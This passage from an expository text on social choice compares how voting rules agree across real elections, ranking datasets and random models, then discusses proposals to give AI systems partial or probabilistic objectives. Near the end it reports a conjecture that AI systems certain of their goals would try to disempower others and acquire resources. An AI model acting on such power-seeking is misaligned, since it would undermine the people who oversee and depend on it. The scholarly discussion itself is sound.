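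On the first scale, plurality and Borda disagree about two of the ten pairs: Bray and C, and D and E. On the second, they disagree only about D and E, and all the rules just mentioned elect Bray. Chance could also explain C's lead over Bray. At least 10,914 voters listed one or both of them, and each of those voters moved the gap between them by at least one point, so random variation would typically shift the gap by about 104 points (the square root of 10,914) or more.

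This chance variation matters to the agreement test if the claim is about all the association's members. The ballots are then only a sample, and some of the doubt about Bray and C comes from not knowing the preferences of members who didn't vote. If the claim is only about the people who voted, their ballots are the whole profile and there is nothing to estimate.

### Public elections

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 instant-runoff elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. This excludes the easier cases, since a candidate with such a majority wins under both plurality and instant runoff and beats every rival head to head. Even so, 181 of the 182 elections had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179. In three elections, removing one or more losing candidates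 would have changed the winner.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in larger collections.

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 | 99.63% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.69% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.62% |

The American figure includes 28 elections for APA officers. The internet polls come from a free website where anyone can ask a group to rank anything. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, while the American elections averaged five candidates and about 70,000 voters. Two options can easily tie in a poll with so few ballots, and an option that ties with another does not beat all the others. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may therefore have had no majority cycle.

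Even when majority voting identifies a single best candidate, other rules may elect someone else. Calia and colleagues compared winners under five methods in 521 elections, 452 of them political and most of the rest in trade unions. The methods were plurality, Borda, instant runoff, head-to-head majority and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. All five produced the same winner in 85.4% of the elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, instant runoff elected that candidate 98.4% of the time, Borda 94.8% and plurality 91.3%.

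Full agreement was more common in the political elections, at 88.1%, which implies a rate of only about two-thirds in the other 69 elections. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political data include more one-sided races. One such race was Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after his last rival had withdrawn. Disagreements became more common as elections got closer, so the rules are most likely to conflict when the losers have the most reason to question the choice of rule.

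All of these percentages concern winners, so none of them measures the size of the core. That requires looking at individual elections.

### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, used instant runoff to elect its mayor in 2009. The main candidates were the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll, and the Republican Kurt Wright. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots as they stood once only these three remained.

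| First choice | Next Kiss | Next Montroll | Next Wright | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Wright had the most first-place votes. Montroll had the fewest, so instant runoff eliminated him, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. He would also have won under Borda, with 26,162 points on the original ballots to 23,405 for Kiss and 23,046 for Wright.

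| Rule | Ranking of the three |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Wright, Kiss, Montroll |
| Instant runoff, by elimination | Kiss, Wright, Montroll |
| Borda | Montroll, Kiss, Wright |
| Head-to-head majority | Montroll, Kiss, Wright |

The four rules don't all agree on how to rank any two of the three candidates, because plurality exactly reverses the majority ranking, as it did with the 55 voters. Dropping plurality adds one comparison to the core, Kiss over Wright. Dropping the ranking by elimination as well leaves a complete order with Montroll first. Someone who accepts only Borda and majority could therefore say that Burlington determinately preferred Montroll to Kiss, who became mayor, but someone who also accepts plurality could not.

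All four rules rank Montroll above the other two candidates on the ballot, Dan Smith and James Simpson. So even with plurality included, Burlington had some determinate preferences, but none about which of the leading three candidates should be mayor.

It is also possible to check every positional scoring rule at once. Give one point for a first place, *t* points for a second, with *t* between 0 and 1, and nothing to anyone else. The scores are:

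> Montroll: 2,554 + 3,556*t*
> Kiss: 2,982 + 1,827*t*
> Wright: 3,297 + 1,138*t*

Wright wins if *t* is below about 0.31, and Montroll wins if it is higher. Kiss, who was re-elected, wins under none of these rules, because he overtakes Wright only when *t* is above about 0.46, where Montroll is already ahead of both.

If Wright had not run, Kiss would have lost to Montroll. Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff in 2010, though the city later brought it back for council elections. Something similar happened in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Nick Begich, a Republican, beat both his main rivals head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

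### Oakland, 2022

The 2022 race for school director in Oakland's District 4 had no Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for the three official candidates.

| First choice | Next Hutchinson | Next Manigo | Next Resnick | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | – | 3,563 | 2,337 | 2,327 | 8,227 |
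| Manigo | 4,194 | – | 2,150 | 1,846 | 8,190 |
| Resnick | 3,095 | 3,180 | – | 3,740 | 10,015 |

Hutchinson beats Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Todd and Volić's figures for the same race have slightly different margins but the same cycle.

Officials first declared Resnick elected, because a wrong software setting had left some ballots out of the first round. The corrected count eliminated Manigo by 37 votes and elected Hutchinson. Under a two-candidate runoff, the winner would have depended on when officials transferred the 269 write-in votes. If they had chosen the two finalists before the transfer, Manigo would have finished 29 votes ahead of Hutchinson and lost the runoff to Resnick. If they had transferred the votes first, Hutchinson would have reached the runoff and won.

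Even "the Borda winner" is ambiguous here. A ballot that listed only Resnick gave him two points, but it is unclear what the other two candidates should get. McCune and Wilson (2026) describe three conventions in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, which give those candidates zero, half a point or one point each.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Resnick, Hutchinson, Manigo |
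| Instant runoff, by elimination | Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo |
| Head-to-head majority | a cycle |
| Borda, 0 points if unlisted | Resnick 24,517, Hutchinson 23,743, Manigo 23,123 |
| Borda, ½ point if unlisted | Resnick 26,603.5, Hutchinson 26,536, Manigo 26,156.5 |
| Borda, 1 point if unlisted | Hutchinson 29,329, Manigo 29,190, Resnick 28,690 |

With either of the first two versions of Borda, the rules all agree on only one comparison, ranking Resnick over Manigo. The third version ranks Manigo over Resnick, which leaves the core empty. So whether this electorate determinately preferred Resnick to Manigo depends on how many points Borda gives a blank space.

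The core also depends on how a believer in majority rule handles the cycle, even if nobody changes their mind about a candidate. Replacing raw majority with Copeland empties the core, as it did for the seven voters with a cycle. A method called ranked pairs disregards the narrowest majority in such a cycle, here Manigo's lead of 48 over Hutchinson, and ranks the three Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. If ranked pairs replaces raw majority, every rule in the table, including all three versions of Borda, ranks Hutchinson above Manigo.

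Methods for resolving cycles can also disagree with each other. Todd and Volić examined 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, two American and 14 Scottish. Three established methods, including ranked pairs, picked the same winner wherever there were no ties. Todd and Volić's own method, BallotRank, which adapts Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, agreed with the other three in only six of the 16 elections.

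### What the blanks hide

Partial ballots made the Oakland result harder to interpret, but they may also explain much of the agreement elsewhere. If every voter ranked only one candidate, all the rules Calia and colleagues compared would elect the same person. Across 430 elections, they found that 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4% completed the ballot. They suspect, but have not proved, that the rules disagree more as fewer voters rank only one candidate.

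Some voters were not allowed to rank every candidate. Minneapolis, for example, lets people rank only three, however many are standing. Such limits made a complete ranking impossible in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections. In 57 of those 72, the winner of the last round had the support of less than half of everyone who voted, compared with 38 of the other 110.

In Oakland, each margin in the cycle was smaller than the number of voters who expressed no preference between the two candidates. Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes, but 3,740 people listed only Resnick. If just over half of them (1,895) preferred Hutchinson to Manigo and the rest preferred Manigo, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner had they all ranked both. The cycle may therefore be a result of voters leaving candidates unranked.

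Burlington's result is harder to attribute to incomplete ballots. For Kiss to beat Montroll head-to-head, 940 of the 1,289 voters who listed only Wright would have to prefer Kiss. But the Wright voters who ranked one above the other favoured Montroll by about three to one.

When ballots are partial, the test may have found a gap in the voters' preferences or only in the record of them. A voter who leaves two names off may prefer one to the other without writing it down, in which case the full profile exists but is unknown. She may instead have no preference between them, in which case the blank is accurate. The ballot doesn't show which is true, so a conflict between rules on partial ballots doesn't establish that the group's preference is indeterminate, and agreement doesn't establish that it is determinate.

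Officials also have to interpret ambiguous ballots before they can apply any voting rule. In a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, the software reported a tie between Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez, with 8,529 votes each. The city stopped reading a ballot at the first rank with two names marked. McCune calculates that if Portland had skipped that rank and read on, as Minneapolis does, Mazer would have led by 8,552 to 8,539. A hand recount eventually put Rodriguez ahead by a few votes.

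In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated elections to see how partial ballots affect the results. They used answers to a large survey of American political attitudes to place 100,001 simulated voters per state on a line from left to right. They picked three or four of these voters at random as candidates and had every voter rank the candidates by distance. They repeated this 100,000 times for each state and set of assumptions.

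McCune and colleagues modeled elections with four candidates on a line of length 1 and voters clustered on the left and right. When voters ranked every candidate, the instant-runoff winner was on average 0.142 from the median voter, about 41% further than the Condorcet winner at 0.101. When voters listed only candidates within a certain distance of themselves, chosen so that about a third of voters named just one, the averages were 0.148 and 0.144, a gap of less than 3%.

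Nearly all of this convergence came from the Condorcet winners moving away from the centre. In the simulation, a left-wing voter who lists only a left-wing candidate no longer helps the centrist against the right-wing candidate. The candidate who wins every head-to-head contest on the ballots may differ from the one who would win on the voters' full preferences. Shortening ballots at random had a weaker effect in some states, including Michigan, so the result depends on why voters stop ranking.

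The convergence is in how moderate the winners are on average, and the two methods can still elect different people. In one Michigan simulation with partial ballots, abstention and some confusion about where candidates stood, the average distances were similar, but the winners differed about 35% of the time, which counts as disagreement under the agreement test. Instant runoff more often chose moderates on one side, and Condorcet voting those on the other.

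Voting rules disagree much less often in real elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports overwhelming agreement between instant runoff and Condorcet methods in about 4,000 elections. One likely reason is that real candidates are not picked at random from the electorate.

### Who gets onto the ballot

A public election with many names on the ballot may have only two or three serious candidates. McCune and colleagues know of no real single-winner instant-runoff election with five or more viable candidates. The 55 voters had five viable candidates, so public elections are weak evidence about how often the rules would disagree in a five-way contest. The APA elections are better evidence. In 2007, every candidate had more than a tenth of the first-place votes, and the rules still agreed on most pairs of candidates.

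The voting rule also influences who runs. If two similar candidates would split the vote under plurality, their party has a reason to run only one of them, and a conflict between plurality and Borda may never appear. Alaska uses a plurality primary to cut the field to four before voters rank anyone. McCune and colleagues suggest that under a Condorcet method, candidates might move towards the centre, or a third or fourth candidate might see no reason to enter. Recounting Alaska's ballots under another rule keeps the same candidates, so it cannot show what would have happened if Alaska had used that rule from the start.

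Recounting the same ballots under different rules is the right way to apply the agreement test, but it covers only the options on the ballot. If parties or primaries have already removed the options that would have divided the rules, that partly explains a high rate of agreement. The same group might have a much smaller core, as a share of all pairs, if its members ranked every potential candidate.

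The test also needs ballots that express what voters really want. Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues considered the APA ballots likely to be sincere. Graham-Squire and McCune think strategic voting under instant runoff is rare because it is so hard to get right. Alaska offered an unusual chance to check, because the same three candidates ran twice in 2022, joined by a minor fourth the second time. In August, some supporters of the Republican Sarah Palin could have elected their second choice, Begich, by ranking him first. Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign that voters had changed tactics in November.

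Voters do sometimes change how many candidates they rank. Palin urged her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did. Some may have had no second choice and others may have followed her advice, but their ballots look the same.

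## How often rules disagree on cities, athletes and songs

Parties and primaries shorten the ballot before a public election, so researchers who want to test voting rules on longer lists can use rankings compiled for other purposes. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) presents 7,582 "elections" built from such rankings in sport, music charts and published indices. Its main analysis uses twelve datasets, in which the candidates are athletes, teams, songs or places and each vote is a ranking of them.

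| Candidates | One vote | Pairs that every vote orders the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Martial arts fighters | one week's official ranking | 89% |
| Songs, over a month | one day's Spotify chart in one country | 74% |
| College football teams, over a season | one week's ranking by one media outlet | 67% |
| Tennis players | one week's world ranking | 58% |
| College football teams, in one week | one outlet's ranking | 52% |
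| Songs, on one day | one country's Spotify chart | 14% |
| Universities | one criterion from a published league table | 9% |
| Tour de France riders | one stage | 8% |
| Formula 1 drivers, over a season | one race | 8% |
| Formula 1 drivers, in one race | one lap | 5% |
| Countries | one indicator related to happiness | under 1% |
| Cities | one indicator of quality of life | under 1% |

To make the datasets comparable, Boehmer and Schaar deleted candidates and votes until every vote ranked every candidate. They built 500 elections from each dataset by drawing 15 candidates and 30 votes at random. They put each vote back before the next draw, so an election can contain several copies of the same vote. The city dataset has only twelve votes, each ranking 216 cities, so all 500 city elections reuse those twelve rankings.

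Laps of a motor race don't have preferences, so these data show how rules behave on different profiles, not what any group wants. There may be a fact about which football team is strongest. If so, a conflict between rules is a sign that we don't know that fact, as with the jurors. The city indicators are more like the dimensions of health. Big cities tend to have good access to healthcare but dirty air, and someone has to decide how much each matters.

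### The same winner

Boehmer and Schaar compared plurality, the two-candidate runoff, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland. The same rules, with head-to-head majority in place of Copeland, produced five different winners for Malkevitch's 55 voters.

In 86% of the elections, one candidate beat every other head to head, making it the Condorcet winner. The share was about 96% in the top five datasets in the table but only 37% for cities. In a further 8% of all elections, and 28% of the city elections, some candidate lost no contest but tied at least one. The even number of votes makes 15 to 15 ties possible, so the study's design explains some of the elections without a Condorcet winner. Condorcet winners were still less common than in the public elections, where they almost always existed.

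Pairs of rules usually chose the same winner. The two runoff methods agreed most often, in 96% of elections, while Borda and plurality agreed least often, in 74%.

The agreement test requires all the rules to agree, and the figures for pairs give only an upper limit on how often that happens. Borda and plurality share a winner in 74% of the elections, so all five rules can share one in at most 74%.

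We can also calculate a minimum for winner agreement. When there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland always elects that candidate, instant runoff does so 94% of the time, and plurality and Borda each do so 88% of the time. Ties aside, a Condorcet winner with the most first places also wins the two-candidate runoff, so that rule fails only when plurality does. At least one rule therefore fails to elect the Condorcet winner in at most 6 + 12 + 12 = 30% of these elections. In the other 70%, or about 60% of all the elections, the five rules elect the same candidate, so winner agreement holds between 60% and 74% of the time.

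All five rules choose the same winner much less often for cities. Plurality elects the Condorcet winner in only 46% of the city elections that have one, so all five rules elect a Condorcet winner in at most 17% of all city elections.

When there is no Condorcet winner, agreement between the two runoff methods falls to 82%, and agreement between every other pair of rules falls by 27 to 48 percentage points. The rules then split into two groups. Plurality and the two runoffs, which count first places, form one group, and Borda and Copeland form the other.

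Some of this disagreement comes from ties. In elections with no Condorcet winner, Copeland produces a tie for first place 37% of the time and instant runoff 31%. When Boehmer and Schaar broke ties by a fixed order of the candidates, plurality and instant runoff agreed in half of these elections. If sharing at least one tied winner counts as agreement, they agree in 71%.

### The same ranking

The rules agreed much less about the order of all 15 candidates. Boehmer and Schaar measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. They added a sixth method, the Kemeny ranking, which reverses as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny had average correlations above 0.5 with each other. For cities, most pairs of rules gave uncorrelated rankings.

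A low correlation between two rules can come from ties rather than opposite verdicts. The 30 votes in an election had about four different first choices on average, so about eleven of the 15 candidates had no first places. Plurality ties those eleven with one another, and they account for 55 of the 105 pairs. These ties probably explain an odd result for the fighters, whose rankings hardly change from week to week. Plurality had a very low correlation with every other rule, while the other rules all had correlations of at least 0.63 with one another.

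A tie still keeps a pair out of the agreed core. If plurality is one of the rules, the core therefore contains, on average, fewer than half of the pairs in these elections, whatever the other rules do.

Someone who admits only Borda and Copeland can expect more agreement. Both rules respect unanimity, so their core contains at least the pairs that every vote orders the same way. These make up 32% of pairs on average and 89% for the fighters. For the cities, unanimity guarantees almost no agreement, because in nearly every pair each city beats the other on at least one indicator.

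The two sets of Spotify elections come from the same charts. Within one country, the order of songs changes little from day to day, but on any one day the charts of different countries have little in common. So whom we count as the group can affect how much of a core there is.

### What random voters would do

Theorists have also calculated how often rules would agree if preferences were random, mostly using two models. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings. In the *impartial culture* model, each voter picks one of the six as if by rolling a die. In *impartial anonymous culture*, every combination of totals for the six rankings is equally likely. With two voters, for example, there are 21 possible combinations, and in six of them both voters have the same ranking. The chance that the two voters agree completely is therefore 6/21, or about 29%, compared with 1/6, or about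 17%, under impartial culture.

Wilson and Pritchard (2007), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, treated the model with equally likely totals as a geometry problem. The shares of the electorate with each ranking are six numbers that add up to 1, so each possible electorate is a point in a five-dimensional solid. A condition such as "*a* beats *b* under Borda" holds on one side of a flat cut through the solid. As the number of voters grows, the probability of an outcome approaches the fraction of the solid's volume where all the conditions for that outcome hold.

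With three candidates, all positional scoring rules elect the same winner exactly when plurality and antiplurality do, by the earlier test with top-*k* counts. Wilson and Pritchard found that this happens with probability 113/216.

| Three candidates, all totals equally likely | Same winner | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda | 82.4% | 56.5% |
| Antiplurality and Borda | 68.7% | 56.5% |
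| All positional scoring rules | 52.3% | 29.6% |
| All common rules | 51.3% | – |

"All common rules" adds the methods that always elect a Condorcet winner and the runoffs based on scoring rules. Adding them lowers the figure by only one percentage point, so in this model most of the conflict already occurs among the scoring rules.

The dice model gives similar results. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes studied it in *On the probability that all decision rules select the same winner* (2000). *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, by Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, reports the 2000 result as a 0.501 probability that all the common rules agree. In a companion paper, *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles* (2000), Merlin and colleagues calculated that all scoring rules agree with probability 0.535. In 1.8% of elections, the scoring rules all choose the same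 candidate, but that candidate is not the Condorcet winner.

Condorcet constructed an election of this last kind. Of its 81 voters, 41 prefer Pierre to Paul and 60 prefer Pierre to Jacques, so Pierre is the Condorcet winner. But Paul has 39 first places to Pierre's 31, and each is in the top two on 70 ballots. Paul therefore leads under every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second.

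El Ouafdi, Lepelley and Smaoui (2019) found in *Probabilities of electoral outcomes* that, when all totals are equally likely, adding a fourth candidate lowers the probability that all scoring rules pick the same winner from 52.3% to 26.2%. With four candidates, the choice of scoring rule can therefore change the winner in about three-quarters of cases.

### Why real rankings look different

Plurality and Borda chose the same winner in 74% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, not far below the 82% that the model gives for three candidates. If preferences were as random as the model assumes, we would expect the two rules to agree very rarely with 15 candidates.

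In the dice model, the electorate is almost evenly divided over every pair of candidates. If a million people choose their rankings by rolling dice, the typical margin between two candidates is about a thousand votes, or 0.1%. Merlin and colleagues call the dice assumption rather extreme. The model with equally likely totals allows lopsided electorates, but it makes a nearly unanimous electorate as probable as an evenly divided one, and nobody has a reason to expect that of real voters.

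More structured models can give almost any rate of agreement. Suppose five candidates stand in a line from left to right and every voter has single-peaked preferences, meaning that, as in Black's groups, she likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked, and six of those put the middle candidate first. Mousseau and colleagues show that if each of the 16 is equally likely and there are 600 voters, plurality and Borda both choose the middle candidate with probability at least 0.98.

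Suppose instead that each of the five candidates is equally likely to be a voter's favourite, and that she ranks the rest by repeatedly choosing at random between the nearest remaining candidates on the left and right. Borda still tends to elect the middle candidate. But the five candidates now get equal numbers of first places on average, so plurality elects each of them about a fifth of the time. In a large electorate, the two rules therefore agree in only about one election in five. Both models are standard ways of generating voters along a political spectrum, and a researcher who tried only one could be badly misled about how often the rules agree.

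A simple explanation for the agreement that Boehmer and Schaar found is that the votes in many of the datasets are nearly identical. Tennis players, for instance, keep the points they win for about a year, so each week's ranking closely resembles the last. A left-to-right order explains little of the agreement, because only 79 of the 6,000 elections were single-peaked, and in 78 of those all 30 votes had the same first choice.

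### Electing several people at once

When a group elects a committee under a proportional rule, a large enough bloc of like-minded voters gets a matching share of the seats. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) compares such rules on 1,070 Scottish council elections, most of which had six to nine candidates for three or four seats.

Scotland uses the single transferable vote. Candidates who reach a quota win seats, their surplus votes pass to other candidates at reduced weight, and the weakest candidates drop out. Bardal and colleagues compared this system with a variant called Meek's method and with the expanding approvals rule, which looks for candidates whom a quota of voters rank first, then for candidates whom a quota rank first or second, and so on down the ballot.

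The Scottish and Meek versions chose different committees in 108 elections. Expanding approvals differed from the Scottish version in 262 elections and from Meek's in 230. Each election where the three rules didn't all agree accounts for at least two of these 600 differences, so there were between 262 and 300 such elections. All three proportional rules therefore chose the same committee in between 72% and 75.5% of the elections.

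When the rules disagreed, it was usually about one seat. In Midlothian in 2012, seven candidates stood for three seats. All three rules elected Milligan of Labour and Constable of the Scottish National Party. The Scottish version gave the last seat to Baxter, a Green, while the other two rules gave it to Milliken, also of Labour. If these three rules are the admissible ones, the voters determinately wanted Milligan and Constable on the council, but it was indeterminate whom they wanted as the third member. A test that compared only whole committees would miss the determinate preference for Milligan and Constable.

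As with single winners, the result depends on which rules are admissible. Another method runs instant runoff once for each seat, which can let a bare majority win every seat. It chose a different committee from the Scottish version in 45% of elections but broke the standard proportionality requirement in only nine of the 1,070. Someone who wants to exclude it as disproportional will therefore usually have to cite elections other than the one in dispute.

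### When to expect disagreement

Boehmer and Schaar conclude that the well-known agreement among voting rules may hold only with a Condorcet winner or many voters per candidate. Earlier studies had mostly used three to five candidates, often with thousands of voters. The calculations for three and four candidates suggest that the number of options matters even with unlimited voters. A Condorcet winner makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as the example with 55 voters shows.

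People could ask an AI system to help with choices that have these features or lack them. If a company asks a million users which of two styles its assistant should adopt, every rule that meets May's conditions gives the same answer. But if a family of five asks an assistant to choose among 200 holiday flats, at least 195 will be nobody's first choice, and one person changing their mind could change the winner under several rules.

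An AI system that writes its own options, such as drafts of a letter or plans for a project, can also make the list any length. Cutting the list to two or three options would make the rules agree more often, but whoever chooses which options stay would have some of the power of Riker's agenda setters.

Whether there will be a Condorcet winner is harder to guess, because it depends on how much the people consulted already agree. If the system compares options by cost, safety and speed instead of by people's rankings, its problem is more like ranking the cities. Cheap options are often slow or unsafe, and the criteria need not count equally, as with the dimensions of health.

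## Proposals to give AI systems an incomplete ranking of outcomes

Programmers often give an AI system its goal as a function that scores every outcome, which puts all outcomes in one complete order. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not work this way. His examples included autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. He wanted such systems to have uncertain objectives. An uncertain objective could be a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orders, so that a system might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another.

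Eckersley drew the argument from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, rather than from voting. He thought AI systems might escape Arrow's theorem, for instance if they could compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Four populations in a circle

In the four populations below, any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
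|---|---|---|
| *P*: 1,000 people at level 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| *Q*: the same 1,000 at level 101, plus a million at level 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| *R*: 1,001,000 people at level 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| *S*: 1,001,000 people at level 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

Eckersley took four conditions from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, each of which sounds reasonable:

- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse. So *Q* is at least as good as *P*.
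- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even at a level only a little above the worst off. If a million is enough, *R* is at least as good as *Q*.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and one is perfectly equal, with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better. So *S* is better than *R*.
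- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If *P* is such a population, it is at least as good as *S*.

Together these make *P* better than itself, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all four.

Eckersley argued that learning goals from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because a learned order that ranks everything still has to break one of the conditions. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't avoid it either, because a rate that suits today's population could let the total far outweigh the average if technology allowed a much larger population. Some philosophers give up a condition and accept, for example, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that into a machine while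 people disagree so much about it.

### Why one gap is not enough

A system with a partial order can leave a condition open by not ranking the two outcomes it concerns. Eckersley proved that the system must leave at least two conditions open to avoid a cycle like this without breaking any condition outright.

For the proof, let the conditions require

> *w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ … ≤ *w*ₙ ≤ *w*₁,

where ≤ means "is no better than", at least one step is strict, and each step comes from a different condition. Suppose the system leaves only the last comparison open, the one between *w*ₙ and *w*₁. All the earlier steps hold, so by transitivity *w*₁ ≤ *w*ₙ. But then the system does rank *w*₁ and *w*ₙ, so it has not left that comparison open. The same reasoning applies to any other single step, because the cycle can start anywhere. Leaving no comparison open just brings back the original impossibility, so at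 least two must be open.

Two rankings can be enough. Suppose the only admissible ways to rank the four populations are by total welfare and by average welfare. Total welfare ranks them *S, R, Q, P*, and average welfare ranks them *P, S, R, Q*. Both rank *S* above *R* and *R* above *Q*, but they differ on where *P* belongs. The comparisons they share therefore satisfy inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance, and leave dominance addition and quality open.

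The gaps in the ranking don't determine what the system should do. If it must bring about either *P* or *S* and picks *S*, it acts just as a system that rejected the quality condition would.

### Probabilities in place of gaps

With a probability distribution, the system's ranking has some probability of violating each condition. Eckersley proved that for a cycle of *n* conditions, at least one of these probabilities must be 1/*n* or more. Every complete order violates at least one condition, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and *n* numbers that add up to at least 1 can't all be below 1/*n*. For the four populations, some condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. If the system thinks total and average welfare are equally likely to be the right standard, dominance addition and quality each have a 50% chance of being violated.

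A system has more to act on if it assigns probabilities to possible rankings than if it leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley suggests, among other options, that the system take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the second's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Choosing the likelier winner of each pair is riskier because it can produce a cycle. If the orders *x, y, z*; *y, z, x*; and *z, x, y* are equally probable, the system would rank *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, as would majority votes in an electorate split evenly between those orders.

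The two forms also fit different views of why a comparison is uncertain. As with "healthier", probabilities suit an epistemicist, who thinks one order is correct though nobody knows which, and gaps suit someone who thinks there is no fact about which order is correct.

Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectured that systems certain about their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain systems would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He didn't prove either conjecture, and the second may be wrong because money and computing power help with nearly any goal. All the complete orders might therefore rank outcomes in which the system has more of them higher, even if the orders have little else in common.

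### Agreement among people

Arrhenius's conditions express common intuitions about populations and don't depend on any particular group's preferences. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) starts from people's preferences. It distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society. If a recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its owner wanted, but increases political polarisation, it has direct alignment without social alignment.

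Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory complete ranking for society. They therefore define a socially aligned system as one whose choices respect a partial order, made up of the comparisons on which members of society generally agree. Their partial order depends on agreement among people, while the agreed core depends on agreement among voting rules. Malkevitch's 55 voters are not unanimous about any pair of the five candidates, so a version of the definition that required unanimity would let a system elect any of them. The core of Borda and majority allows only D and E.

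They also allow a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement. That wouldn't help the 55 voters much, since the largest majority on any comparison is 43, or 78%. A lower standard can also produce cycles, in which case the result is not a partial order. Ten options are enough for a cycle when the standard is 90%, by the formula in Ingham's discussion of quotas.

Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and under strict unanimity an extra person can remove comparisons but not add them. But an extra voter can add comparisons to the core on which the voting rules agree. For example, if two people who rank the candidates D, E, C, B, A joined the 55 voters, D would beat E under both Borda and majority, and the core would rank every pair.

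People who disagree may still agree on who should decide. Korinek and Balwit give the example of companies, which most people think should be free to design their own products within the law. In other conflicts, anything the AI system does is contentious, and Korinek and Balwit leave those conflicts to political institutions.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had earlier proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people *would* want, which can differ from what they ask for. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would want box B if he knew. Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole, asking what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to the ones we would like to have. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes cohere. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's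 *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he added that where the wishes diverge, the system should keep satisfactory options open rather than try to decide between them.

Yudkowsky's coherence is less strict than unanimity, and it depends on how strongly people want things. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. The agreement test requires every voting rule to rank *x* above *y*, whether *x* is a new policy or the old one.

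### Who counts, and how to find out what they want

To compare the 10% with the 60%, a designer needs to measure how strongly people want something and compare that strength between people. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that any proposal of this sort depends on choosing whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because it needs some answer to each before it can work out what society wants.

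Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive. If it learns only from its passengers, it may drive fast and pollute more, which harms everyone outside the car. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. Even a single passenger may give conflicting evidence. An environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly will seem to prefer driving fast if the car watches her and driving slowly if it asks her.

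Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future. Their annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes a future benefit worth more than the same benefit today, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. He also points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber the living but can't be surveyed.

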